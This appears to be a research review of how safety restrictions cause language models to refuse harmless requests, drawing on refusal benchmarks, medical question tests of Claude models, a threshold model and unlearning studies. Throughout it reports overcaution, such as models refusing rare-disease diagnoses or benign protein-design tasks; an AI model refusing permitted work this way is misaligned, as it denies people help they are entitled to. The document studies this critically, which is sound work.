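How often a model refuses harmless requests also varies with their subject. Al Hasan and Biswas tested Llama 3.1 8B on ToxiGen, a set of hateful and harmless prompts about different groups of people. The model refused 8.6% of the harmless prompts overall, but 16.3% of those about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos. This would fit the hypothesis if harmless talk about these groups has more in common with the hate speech that models learn to refuse, but Al Hasan and Biswas did not measure that. The developer may instead have been more cautious about some groups.

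Refusal training that preserves more reasoning ability can also make a model refuse more harmless requests. Xie and colleagues' model kept much more of its reasoning score after training on the original STAR-1 data than after training on R1-ACT (40.7% against 21.1%), but it answered only 49.2% of harmless XSTest requests, compared with 81.2% after R1-ACT. The full R1-ACT dataset shows the model how to judge requests as harmless as well as harmful. When Xie and colleagues trained on just ten R1-ACT examples, all of them harmful requests, the share of harmless requests answered fell to 43.8%.

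### Refusals triggered by wording

Many refusals of harmless requests happen because the requests resemble dangerous ones. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a user who wrote that Judaism was their heritage and that they were proud to be Jewish. Llama 3 8B declined to respond, on the grounds that it could not say anything discriminatory.

In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) took 20 harmless requests that the model Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused and added one of ten alarming words, mostly sexual terms and slurs, to the end. The refusal rate rose 37 percentage points more than it did with neutral words. In nearly all its refusals, the model treated the word as part of the request rather than reacting to the word alone, and a slur at the end of a sentence does make it less clear what the writer wants.

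Xue and colleagues studied more ordinary wording. They had GPT-4o remove the harm from harmful training questions while keeping everything else. For example, a question about how to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about getting documents from an office cabinet legally and securely. GPT-4o then rewrote the harmless versions to be less and less like the originals.

| Harmless version of a training question | Refused by Llama 3 | Refused by Llama 2 |
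|---|---|---|
| Closest to the original | 71% | 67% |
| Light rewording | 71% | 66% |
| Some details removed | 64% | 62% |
| Only the general aim kept | 45% | 32% |

Before the training, the Llama 3 model refused at most 4% of each group. Afterward, it refused groups closer to the training questions more often, as expected if a training step raises the tendency to refuse in proportion to overlap. Xue and colleagues also found that, in Llama 2's representations of requests from an unrelated benchmark, the harmless requests it refused were closer to the harmless versions of the training questions than the ones it answered were. This is only a correlation, but it is based on the model's own representations instead of a person's idea of similarity.

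Models still refused even the most distant versions about a third to half of the time, and the same kind of training made them refuse school maths problems too. Crude refusal training therefore increases refusals broadly and increases them further near the refused topic, but the broad effect is easier to remove. When Xue and colleagues replaced the 22,000 ordinary instructions with 248 harmless examples based on the refused questions, the Llama 3 model refused 1% of school maths problems instead of 96%. It still refused 59% of the difficult requests in OR-Bench, compared with 17% before any refusal training.

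Ordinary benchmarks can miss refusals of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested two defences added to a finished model. With either defence, the model refused fewer than 1% of standard science, maths and coding questions. On XSTest, which checks for refusals of harmless questions that look harmful, the defences raised the refusal rate by 8 and 16 percentage points.

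### When harmless and harmful requests need the same knowledge

A better model can learn that asking how to kill a computer program is harmless. Requests for information with both harmless and harmful uses are harder to deal with, because a toxicologist and a poisoner may ask the same question without saying why.

RefusalBench shows how similar such requests can be. Its 141 biology prompts come in groups of three that set the same kind of task, such as designing a protein that binds tightly to a target. In one group, the target is a human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, or a bacterial toxin. The method is the same in each case, and a protein that binds to the toxin might make a good antidote.

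A simple model shows how the cost of refusals grows as harmless and harmful requests become harder to tell apart. Suppose that a system gives every request a risk score and refuses those above a threshold. The scores of harmless requests follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Those of harmful requests have the same spread around a higher mean, $d$. In a normal distribution, 95% of values lie above the point 1.645 standard deviations below the mean, so a developer who wants to stop 95% of harmful requests must set the threshold at $d - 1.645$. The share of harmless requests refused is then

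$$1 - \Phi(d - 1.645),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$.

If the means are four standard deviations apart, the threshold is 2.355 and the system refuses about 1% of harmless requests. If they are two standard deviations apart, the threshold drops to 0.355 and the system refuses about 36%. The table shows results for other separations and levels of strictness.

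| Distance between the means, $d$ | Harmless refused, stopping 80% of harmful | Stopping 95% | Stopping 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 8.8% | 25% |
| 2 | 12% | 36% | 63% |
| 1 | 44% | 74% | 91% |

An entangled topic has a small $d$, which increases refusals of harmless questions at every level of strictness and makes extra strictness add more of them. Going from 95% to 99% adds about 4 percentage points of these refusals when the means are four apart, and about 27 when they are two apart. A lenient restriction can hide most of the difference between an isolated topic and an entangled one, as it can for capability loss in Young's theory.

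When harmful requests are rarer, a larger share of refusals falls on harmless requests. If one request in a thousand is harmful and the system refuses 95% of those, it refuses about 10 harmless requests for every harmful one at $d = 4$, and about 380 at $d = 2$.

In practice, some harmless requests will be closer to the harmful ones than others. Suppose that 95% of harmless requests come from a group whose mean is four standard deviations below the harmful mean, and 5% from a group whose mean is only two below. If the threshold is set to refuse 95% of harmful requests, the system also refuses 2.7% of harmless ones, and two thirds of those refusals fall on the smaller group. The overall rate would look acceptable to the developer, even though people in the smaller group, such as toxicologists or vaccine researchers, would have more than a third of their requests refused.

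The model also separates the two sources of collateral refusals. When wording is the problem, $d$ is small because the system scores requests badly, and better training can increase it. For example, when Sun and colleagues trained without harmless examples, their method refused 42% of safe XSTest requests and averaged 99.0% on two safety tests. When they included harmless examples, it refused 10% and averaged 96.1%. If we treat the safety averages as the share of harmful requests stopped, the first pair of figures implies a $d$ of about 2.5. With the same $d$, a system lenient enough to stop 96.1% of harmful requests would still refuse 22% of harmless ones. Refusing only 10% implies a $d$ of about 3.0, so the harmless examples seem to have taught the system to tell requests apart better, as well as making it more lenient. This calculation is rough because the safe and harmful requests came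 from different benchmarks and their scores may not be normally distributed.

When harmful and harmless requests need the same knowledge, their content limits how large $d$ can be. If a researcher and an attacker send exactly the same words, $d$ is 0, and a system that reads only the request and stops 95% of the attackers also refuses 95% of the researchers. To do better, the system needs other information, such as who the user is, or a way to give a useful answer that leaves out the dangerous part. OpenAI took the second approach when it switched to rewarding safe partial answers.

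The same arithmetic might help explain why the two surveys of models disagreed. If every model separated harmful requests from harmless ones equally well and differed only in its threshold, those that stopped more harmful requests would also refuse more harmless ones, which would produce the strong link that Deniz and colleagues found. If the models differed mainly in how well they separated requests, the link could vanish or reverse. Weidener and colleagues found a similar problem with ranking 19 models by refusals alone, because Grok 4.20 was the best at distinguishing between the study's risk levels but ranked only seventh for how often it refused.

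### Changes that spread from one refused topic to another

Refusals on different topics are also entangled with one another. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) changed how two models with about 7 billion weights each responded to requests on one topic, then checked their refusals on that topic and six others. Changing refusals on cybersecurity mainly affected a category called "safety", while changing refusals on "safety" affected nearly every topic, including cybersecurity and bias.

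Before making these changes, the researchers compared the models' representations of the topics at an early layer, where earlier research suggests that a model starts to compute whether to refuse. In Mistral 7B, cybersecurity was most similar to "safety", while "safety" was similar to all the other topics. The changes then spread in the same pattern, so the similarities predicted where the damage would occur.

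However, this prediction is based on only two starting topics, one of which is so broad that it would probably overlap with any other topic in the list. Mushtaq and colleagues were also loosening refusals, whereas a developer adding a restriction would tighten them, and the effect may not spread the same way in both directions. When the researchers added examples from the other topics to the training, most, but not all, of the lost refusals came back, so a developer who knows which related topics to protect can partly separate even entangled refusals.

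## What have biology restrictions cost in released models?

Anthropic and OpenAI restrict biology in their strongest public models with safeguard classifiers and refusals, which leave most of a model's knowledge in place. The main drawback should therefore be that the models refuse some harmless requests. By contrast, when researchers used unlearning to remove hazardous biology, the model lost virology knowledge. Independent tests in 2026 found a great many refusals of harmless requests, but their number depended at least as much on what each company chose to block as on the subject.

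### Claude Fable 5 on medical questions

Okonkwo and colleagues tested Claude Fable 5 on eight sets of biomedical questions before Anthropic loosened its biology classifier in August 2026. They compared it with GPT-5 and two older Claude models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Fable 5 refused none of the questions in the two sets about medical scans, but at least 8% in each of the other six. The other models refused at most 0.4% of the questions in any of the text-only sets.

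| Questions | Refused by Fable 5 | Correct, refusals counted as wrong | Correct, answered questions only | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, medical licensing exam | 17.4% | 79.7% | 96.6% | 96.0% |
| PubMedQA, research abstracts | 20.0% | 65.0% | 81.3% | 76.6% |
| MedXpertQA, specialist exams | 12.4% | 57.7% | 66.1% | 54.6% |
| MedXpertQA with images | 8.0% | 73.8% | 80.2% | 67.2% |
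| PathVQA, images of tissue | 41.5% | 17.0% | 29.3% | 21.6% |
| RareBench, rare diseases | 99.4% | 0.4% | 4 of 6 | 27.7% |

These losses come from blocked answers rather than lost knowledge, because a classifier doesn't change the model's weights. Fable 5 also did best on both versions of MedXpertQA even with its refusals counted as errors, which would be surprising if it had lost much medical knowledge.

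Fable 5's scores on the questions it answered are harder to interpret because the classifier determined which questions those were. Okonkwo and colleagues compare them with the other models' scores on all the questions and conclude that Fable 5 equals or beats every other model. Their MedQA figures allow a rough check. Fable 5 missed 258 questions through refusals and errors, and all three other models got 215 of those right. Only 36 of the misses were errors, so every other model correctly answered at least 179 of the 222 refused questions. If Fable 5 had also answered just those 179 correctly, it would have scored 93.8% on the full exam, and with all 222 correct it would have scored 97.2%. The other models scored between 94.3% and 96.0%. The comparison therefore shows no sign of lost knowledge, but it doesn't prove that Fable 5 has more knowledge than the other models.

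Many users lost less capability than the refusal rates suggest. In Anthropic's own apps, flagged requests went to Opus 4.8, which answered them instead. Okonkwo and colleagues never saw this happen, and all 1,945 refusals came back under Fable 5's name. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article published by DeepLearning.AI, explains why. The API, which programmers use, refused flagged requests outright unless the tester had switched on the fallback.

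With the fallback on, the loss on MedQA would have been small or zero. Opus 4.8 could answer at least the 179 refused questions, so the two models together would have scored at least 93.8%, compared with 95.0% for Opus 4.8 alone. Redirecting a request loses more capability when the restricted model is much better than its substitute. Little is lost on exam questions that both models can easily answer. The loss is greatest on research problems that only the stronger model can solve, which are also where an attacker would gain most.

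### Basic science and rare diseases

Okonkwo and colleagues found that 92.3% of the MedQA questions Fable 5 refused were preclinical, covering subjects such as anatomy, physiology and pharmacology, compared with 45.1% of those it answered. That means it refused about 30% of the preclinical questions and 3% of the rest. On the version of MedXpertQA with images, which has its own category labels, it refused roughly a third of the basic-science questions and under 4% of the others. Many of the refused questions described a patient but tested knowledge of something like the structure of an antibody or how a drug acts on a receptor.

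The hypothesis predicts this if basic science is closer to hazardous research than patient care is, which seems likely. But Okonkwo and colleagues did not measure closeness, and a simpler explanation is that Anthropic's restrictions were broad at launch. A classifier trained to recognise biology will catch more questions about physiology than about which scan to order, whether or not the physiology is close to anything dangerous. Okonkwo and colleagues thought that a classifier blocking such questions would be working well outside its stated scope, but Anthropic had said in its launch announcement that the scope covered most of biology and chemistry for the time being.

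Each RareBench case lists a patient's symptoms and asks for the ten most likely diagnoses. Fable 5 refused 1,115 of the 1,122 cases. The researchers then reran the refused cases with a plainer prompt that didn't mention rare diseases or clinical decision support, and Fable 5 still refused 1,011 of them (90.7%).

Okonkwo and colleagues conclude that the type of disease best explains these refusals. They give refusal rates for four collections of cases: 99.7% for RAMEDIS, where the refused cases were mostly severe metabolic disorders in children, about 85% for two others, and 48.8% for HMS, where the answered cases were mostly autoimmune diseases in adults. They attribute these rates to the original prompt, but that can't be right, because the rates work out to 622, 34, 315 and 40 refusals, a total of 1,011 rather than 1,115. The four collections, as listed, also contain 1,115 cases in total,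 the same number that they reran. The rates must therefore describe which of the refused cases got through on a second attempt with different wording.

This affects the conclusion because the researchers tested some rival explanations on the original run, where Fable 5 refused almost everything, leaving little variation to explain. For example, they ruled out references to early death because Fable 5 refused 100.0% of cases with such a reference and 98.6% of cases without one. But all seven cases it didn't refuse lacked such a reference, which would happen by chance only about 0.4% of the time. Most of the refused metabolic cases they reviewed also carried a code for death in infancy or childhood, so the metabolic and early-death explanations are hard to separate.

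Part of the pattern may be random. Fable 5 answered two cases of Marfan syndrome from the same collection and refused a third, and the researchers ran each prompt only once. But diagnosing a child's metabolic disorder would not obviously help an attacker, so the near-total refusal on RareBench probably reflects how broad the classifier is rather than real overlap with weapons.

### The same prompts in nineteen models

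RefusalBench separates the effect of the topic from that of company policy more clearly, because every model received the same requests. Weidener and colleagues ran it in May 2026, before Fable 5's release. Each of its 47 prompt groups sets the same protein-design task for a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and either a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled pathogens. The researchers gave each model every prompt five times and used other language models to judge the answers.

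All five authors work for a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and they present refusals mainly as an obstacle to automated research, where one refusal can halt a series of steps. That may have influenced which tasks they counted as legitimate. But they published the main prompts, the code and the judged results, so others can check the counts.

Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. The table gives refusal rates for seven of the nineteen models. The last column covers a separate set of 15 openly harmful requests.

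| Model | Human protein | Dangerous pathogen | Toxin or most controlled pathogen | Openly harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 96% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
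| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% |

Across 18 of the models, the average refusal rate rose about 22 percentage points, from 20.0% for human proteins to 41.8% for the most dangerous targets. The models differed by over 90 points on human proteins alone. A target's risk only matters if the company restricts that target, so the increase varied by model, from almost nothing for Llama to 67 points for Opus 4.6 and 79 for Grok 4.20.

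The openly harmful requests allow a rough comparison of models whose restrictions are equally strong. Seven models refused all of these requests in every trial, yet they refused anywhere from 3.0% to 91.5% of the tasks on human proteins. A company can therefore block openly harmful requests without refusing most harmless protein design. Stopping attackers who disguise their aims is harder, and the fifteen openly harmful requests can't measure how well a model does that. Grok 4.20 helped with some of the tasks on dangerous targets that the Claude models always refused. Whether that is a failure depends on whether those tasks are legitimate research.

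Comparing successive versions of one company's model also gives evidence about refusal policy. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 refused almost exactly the same prompts. Opus 4.7 refused 23 more in most of its trials, 21 of them about human proteins, and didn't stop refusing any. Refusals for the most dangerous targets were already at 100%, so they couldn't rise. We would expect this pattern if the developer had made the system's refusal threshold stricter without improving its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

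Weidener and colleagues also estimate that, for the same kind of task and level of risk, the odds of a refusal were 21 times as high with Anthropic's models as with the others. The estimate is uncertain, with a range of about 6 to 78 times, because only four of the models were Anthropic's. Nearly all of Anthropic's refusals cited its safety policy, in what appeared to be a few standard forms. The researchers therefore treat the result as a measurement of the whole service, including any filter around the model, and not of the model's weights.

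### Which harmless tasks were refused

Among Anthropic's models, refusal rates varied widely by task, even when the target was harmless. For human proteins, the four Claude models refused 10% of requests to predict a protein's structure, 34% to design a molecule that binds to it, and 84% to design an enzyme. They refused every request to make a protein more stable, but there were only three such prompts.

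Weidener and colleagues ranked the types of task in advance by how directly someone could act on the answer, and refusals rose with that ranking. They report a rank correlation of 0.976, but the ranks and rates they list work out to 0.88. This pattern is some of the better evidence that entanglement raises collateral refusals in released models. Knowing how to design an enzyme is useful for making both medicines and toxins, and one company's policy led to many more refusals of enzyme design tasks than of tasks that only describe a protein.

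The order was different for GPT-5.5, another strict model, which refused 97% of requests to write analysis scripts across all levels of risk, compared with 57% of requests to predict structures. The Claude models refused only 35% of script requests about dangerous pathogens, although they refused every other kind of task on such pathogens. If biology alone determined which harmless tasks were hard to separate from harmful ones, strict models should refuse roughly the same tasks. At least part of the ordering must therefore come from how each company trained or filtered its model.

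The same two companies' models refused medical questions much less often. Opus 4.6, which appears in both studies, refused a third of the human-protein tasks in RefusalBench, which are harmless but close to the hazard. In tests by Okonkwo and colleagues, it refused only 0.2% of MedQA and none of RareBench. Fable 5's wider restriction then affected medicine too.

Counting refusals also misses partial answers. In RefusalBench, 15.8% of all responses addressed the task but left out something substantial and included an explicit caveat. Half of the 18 classified models often responded this way for the most dangerous targets but rarely refused outright.

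### Anthropic's changes after the launch

Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons. It said it blocked more in Fable 5 because well-resourced attackers might use the model for risky research and because its models had become better at practical science. In one test, Mythos 5, the same model with fewer restrictions, predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Gene therapies use this kind of virus as a carrier, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

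Anthropic's models did better than specialised protein models on this task without being trained for it. The skill seems to have come from general biological reasoning. If so, it would presumably be very hard to remove through unlearning or filtering without making the model worse at biology as a whole, which would make a classifier more attractive.

At launch, the company reported that Fable 5's classifiers triggered in under 5% of sessions. The rate for biologists could be much higher. If 3% of sessions involved biology and the classifiers redirected all of them and no others, the overall rate would be 3%.

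The August update, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, gives a better idea of how many were unnecessary. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. If the classifier did, and users' requests stayed much the same, about 85% of the earlier fallbacks were for requests that Anthropic was willing to let Fable 5 answer two months later. In September, however, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described the same improvement more narrowly, as 85% fewer triggers on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the narrower description is accurate, total biology fallbacks fell by less than 85%.

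The update mainly helped with everyday health questions, biology education and clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The more careful boundary therefore restored much of the capability lost to people whose work is far from the hazard. The remaining loss falls on people whose work is closest to it, as the hypothesis predicts. Better classification is least able to reduce this loss, because legitimate and harmful work use the same knowledge.

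Collateral refusals also made Claude less attractive to some customers. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests to AI models, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that the interventions were one reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude.

### The same model with fewer safeguards

Anthropic's paired releases allow a cleaner test of how much the safeguards lower performance, because Fable and Mythos have the same weights. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Anthropic reports 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1. On a version of the test for scientific research, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, and attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened.

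The gap in coding is over five points, probably because some of the tasks triggered the cybersecurity classifiers. An Opus model attempted the redirected tasks and presumably succeeded at some, so the classifiers probably affected more than five per cent of tasks. The gap in science is too small to distinguish from noise, since Anthropic put the standard error at about 4 points per model when it ran the same test in September. But the average science score could hide a larger loss in biology, just as a broad average hid the loss in virology after unlearning.

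Safeguards can also distort comparisons on tests that have little to do with biology or hacking. On AutomationBench, which covers business tasks, Fable 5 got a zero on any task where a safeguard intervened. When this happened with Fable 5.1, an Opus model took over the task. The score rose from 17.1% for Fable 5 to 31.4% for Fable 5.1, but some of that rise may come from the different handling of interventions.

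### Biology compared with cybersecurity

Anthropic has published enough about biology and cybersecurity for a limited comparison. The last row of the table compares Mythos 5.2 with Opus 5.5 on one protein design test and two cybersecurity tests. Opus 5.5, which was tested with its safeguards off, belongs to the less powerful model family that handles redirected requests.

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
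|---|---|---|
| Restriction at launch | Most requests about biology and chemistry | Exploiting software flaws and other offensive tasks |
| Reported improvement | About 85% fewer fallbacks | About 60% fewer interventions per coding session |
| Main uses allowed since | Health questions, education, clinical work | Finding software vulnerabilities |
| Still redirected | Life-science research and development | Penetration testing, writing exploits, scanning compiled programs for flaws |
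| Fallback for Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's tests | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 |
| Lead of Mythos 5.2 over Opus 5.5 | 2.5 points | 8.3 and 8.7 points |

The 85% and 60% figures aren't comparable measures of accuracy. The biology figure covers all of Anthropic's products, while the cybersecurity figure covers sessions in Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic also uses 60% for the fall in false positives, which is a different quantity from the fall in interventions. Part of the cybersecurity improvement came from Anthropic allowing Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities, which it had previously restricted. The totals therefore don't separate interventions avoided because the classifier improved from those avoided because Anthropic loosened its rules. The larger cut in biology may mean that the original restriction was broader.

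The remaining restrictions also don't show which subject is more entangled. Finding a software flaw is much the same task whether the goal is to fix it or exploit it, so legitimate and harmful uses overlap heavily in cybersecurity. Yet Anthropic opened that task to the public while keeping professional biology research closed. One reason it gives for strict biology safeguards is that misuse could be catastrophic. Companies restrict subjects more tightly when they expect greater harm, so a model could lose more capability in one subject than in another only because the restrictions there are stricter.

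The last row suggests that a user redirected from Mythos 5.2 to Opus 5.5 would lose less capability in protein design than in hacking. But these are only three tests, and Opus 5.5 has its own safeguards in normal use. A biologist whose request also triggers those would lose much more than 2.5 points.

### Access for approved users

Verifying users reduces refusals of legitimate requests without requiring the classifier to tell identical requests apart. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic planned to offer it to a small number of biology researchers without its biology and chemistry safeguards. By September this plan had become the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. The program gives vetted professionals access to Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for research. A separate Cyber Verification Program covers defensive security work.

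These programmes restore the lost capabilities only for people who can join them. In September, Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organisations, so a vaccine researcher elsewhere faced the public model's restrictions whatever the purpose of their work. Anthropic had expanded both programmes by November, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable 5.2 kept strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity for everyone else.

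OpenAI also uses access controls for GPT-Rosalind-6, a life-science model it released in October 2026. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists trust-based access among the safeguards and covers the model's performance in medicinal chemistry and genomics, two of the fields that a broad biology restriction would affect.

### OpenAI's two layers of safeguards

OpenAI restricts biology in GPT-6.2 Astra, its flagship model, through the model's own refusals and separate classifiers. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of the same underlying model with both layers, with the classifiers off, and with neither layer. With the classifiers off, an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading screening, presumably the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused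 every such request. The versions with both layers had refused them throughout.

An ordinary user would therefore have seen no difference between the early version and the updated one, but the restrictions might have affected capability differently, because only refusal training can lower the model's scores on unrelated tasks. OpenAI's arrangement would let someone measure the effects of the classifiers and of refusal training separately. Running harmless biology questions with the classifiers on and off would show how many the classifiers block. Comparing the refusing model with the unrestricted one on questions that both answer would show whether refusal training had reduced the model's knowledge.

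OpenAI's risk ratings also differ between the two subjects. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rates Astra's cybersecurity capabilities as Critical and its biological and chemical capabilities as High, the level below. If OpenAI bases its safeguards on these ratings, it may restrict cybersecurity more tightly than biology, even though biology is no less entangled in its models than in Anthropic's.

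## Are restrictions on isolated topics cheap?

The hypothesis also predicts that restricting a topic with few connections to other knowledge will reduce the model's capabilities very little. Researchers have tried this with invented people and political subjects, which seem to have little to do with skills like programming.

Some of these restrictions did little to reduce the model's capabilities outside the restricted topic. Where the loss was larger, the topic may have been entangled with others in ways nobody had noticed. Or the rule may have been so crude that it would have blocked harmless requests on any topic, in which case entanglement would not explain the loss.

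### The neighbours of an invented author

When GPT-4 first invented authors for *TOFU* without detailed instructions, they were too alike. Most were born in the 1970s, and their book titles often used the words "echoes" and "whispers". Maini and colleagues therefore gave GPT-4 a birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations for each author.

Removing ten of the fictitious authors from Llama 2 7B still damaged its knowledge of the other 190. Maini and colleagues used gradient difference and scored answers with ROUGE, here the share of the correct answer's words that the model reproduces in the right order. As the score on the ten authors fell, the score on the 190 also fell sharply. Scores on real authors fell less, and scores on general facts hardly changed. The researchers weren't surprised that unlearning biographies can make a model answer questions about Barack Obama's life incorrectly.

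The last two tests are small, so a change of a few points on either could be noise. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026), which still uses the benchmark, lists 100 questions on real authors and 117 on general facts.

The invented authors share no facts, but the answers about them share a format. One answer in the dataset gives the full name of an author born in Kuwait City. Only the last three of its 22 words, "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti", are secret, and the other 19 mostly repeat the question. Gradient ascent raises the average loss over the whole answer, so it mostly makes the model worse at a kind of sentence that it also needs for every other author.

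Bushipaka et al. (2025), in *Standard vs. Modular Sampling*, describe the same problem with real people. Making a model forget when Benedetto Varchi, an Italian historian, was born can affect its answer to when Donald Trump was born. The two men are unrelated, but the questions differ only in the name. They cite earlier work which found that unlearning affects questions with the same syntax more than other kinds of neighbouring questions.

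The model also learned about all 200 fictional authors in one round of fine-tuning, which taught it the facts and the style of answer together. The easiest way to make answers about ten authors less likely may be to undo part of that round. This would harm answers about the other 190 but not about real authors, because the model already knew about those. This explanation and closeness of topic predict the same order of damage, so *TOFU* can't separate them. Real authors also appear in far more of the original training text, which could help protect the model's knowledge of them.

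### Rewording the questions

In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested the role of format. They split each answer into the template and the secret (the names), and tracked the loss on both while the model unlearned ten authors. The loss rose faster on the template than on the names, so unlearning was suppressing the answers' phrasing more than the facts it was meant to remove.

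Yoon and colleagues also compared the questions they wanted the model to forget, which asked for authors' full names, with two other sets. One set asked for other facts about the same authors, and the other asked for the full names of different authors. In the unlearned models, the full-name questions about different authors were much closer to the target questions in both representations and gradients. The researchers took these measurements after unlearning, though, so the damage it did to the model could explain part of the closeness.

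Then they had GPT-4o reword the forget questions in many ways and repeated the unlearning. The table gives the ROUGE scores on the material the model was meant to keep.

| Questions about | Original wording | Varied wording |
|---|---|---|
| Other invented authors | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Real authors | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| General facts | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The facts to forget were the same in both columns, so closeness of topic can't explain the difference. Part of the difference may arise because the model forgot the facts after fewer training steps when it was trained on the varied questions.

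The scores for the other invented authors are less encouraging when compared with Llama 2's score before it was trained on any of them. Maini and colleagues found that it scored 0.36 on these questions, presumably because so much of each answer can be copied from the question. At 0.10, the model did worse than one that had not been trained on these authors, so it had lost the ability to write the sentence as well as the facts. At 0.41, it had recovered the sentence but probably not many of the facts. Varied wording therefore seems to fix the entanglement caused by format, but something else still destroyed most of the knowledge, possibly shared fine-tuning or an overly aggressive unlearning method.

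Newer results suggest that the loss depends largely on the method. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) reports results for six existing methods that also train on the retained authors. ROUGE on the forgotten authors fell to between 36 and 46 out of 100, not far above Llama 2's starting score, while ROUGE on the retained authors stayed between 82 and 89. If the models began near the 98 that Maini and colleagues measured, scores on the retained authors fell by roughly 10 to 16 points. That is a modest loss for fairly thorough forgetting, at least judging by what the models wrote.

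Two of the six methods didn't really make the model forget. Both were variants of preference training, which in this setting usually teaches a model to say that it doesn't know. The resulting models had the lowest ROUGE scores on the authors they were meant to forget, but they still gave the correct answers an average probability of 84%, compared with about 10% for the other four methods.

All six methods also had an advantage that a developer would rarely have, because *TOFU* supplies a complete list of the neighbours that need protecting, written in the same format, and tests the model on questions from that list. Maini and colleagues expect finding a suitable retain set for a real topic to be difficult in itself.

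So the invented authors looked isolated but were entangled with anyone the model has to describe in the same kind of sentence. The pattern was different for hazardous biology, where the clearest losses were in closely related subjects.

### Political refusals in Chinese models

Political censorship is a more realistic example of a restriction that might do little harm to a model's other capabilities, because a model doesn't need to know about the Tiananmen Square massacre to write a program. Chinese rules that took effect in August 2023 require developers to restrict politically sensitive content.

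In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations where possible. They took the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, events censored on Chinese social media, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five models from outside China refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. ChatGLM may have refused so little because the version they tested came out before the rules took effect, though Pan and Xu note that its academic origins could also explain this.

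Thirty of the questions were on less sensitive subjects, which Pan and Xu checked were available on Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine. The gap between Chinese and other models was much smaller on these questions. Pan and Xu use this to argue that weaker technology or different customers can't fully explain the refusals. The smaller gap also suggests that the restriction is fairly narrow, even within Chinese politics.

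*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) also tested questions further from the restricted topic. DeepSeek-R1's answers to 100 questions about sensitive Chinese subjects differed from those of mostly Western models in all ten categories. There was no significant difference on 100 questions about sensitive US politics. This is the clearest evidence here of a restriction that stayed within its topic. There is a similar hint in biology, where Weidener and colleagues found that a developer's home jurisdiction did not predict refusals of protein-design requests.

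R1's political restriction is at least partly in its weights, so it could have damaged other abilities. *R1dacted* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3, a general model that contributed to R1's training, on 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored. V3 censored a much smaller share, which suggests that much of the restriction came from R1's own training. However, some of that difference was guaranteed because the test used only prompts that R1 had censored. In the audit, a copy of R1 hosted by Amazon also gave ordinary answers to the Chinese questions, which is puzzling if the restriction is in the weights.

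These studies don't compare a restricted model with an otherwise identical unrestricted one, so they can't rule out a small general loss of capability. DeepSeek also refused little more than a third of Pan and Xu's questions, and a restriction that incomplete can appear to cause little loss whatever topic it covers.

Some of the wrong answers may not come from a restriction. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist. That could be deliberate evasion, or the model's training data may have contained very little about him because censors had removed most material about him from the Chinese web. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with about 8% for two other Chinese models, which is within the 6% to 10% range of the foreign models.

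State influence on training text also affects models whose developers face no such rules. Fortune (2026) reports on a study in *Nature* that found GPT-4o, Claude Opus and other models could reproduce distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media, at rates from 3% to nearly 10%.

### Questions about other countries

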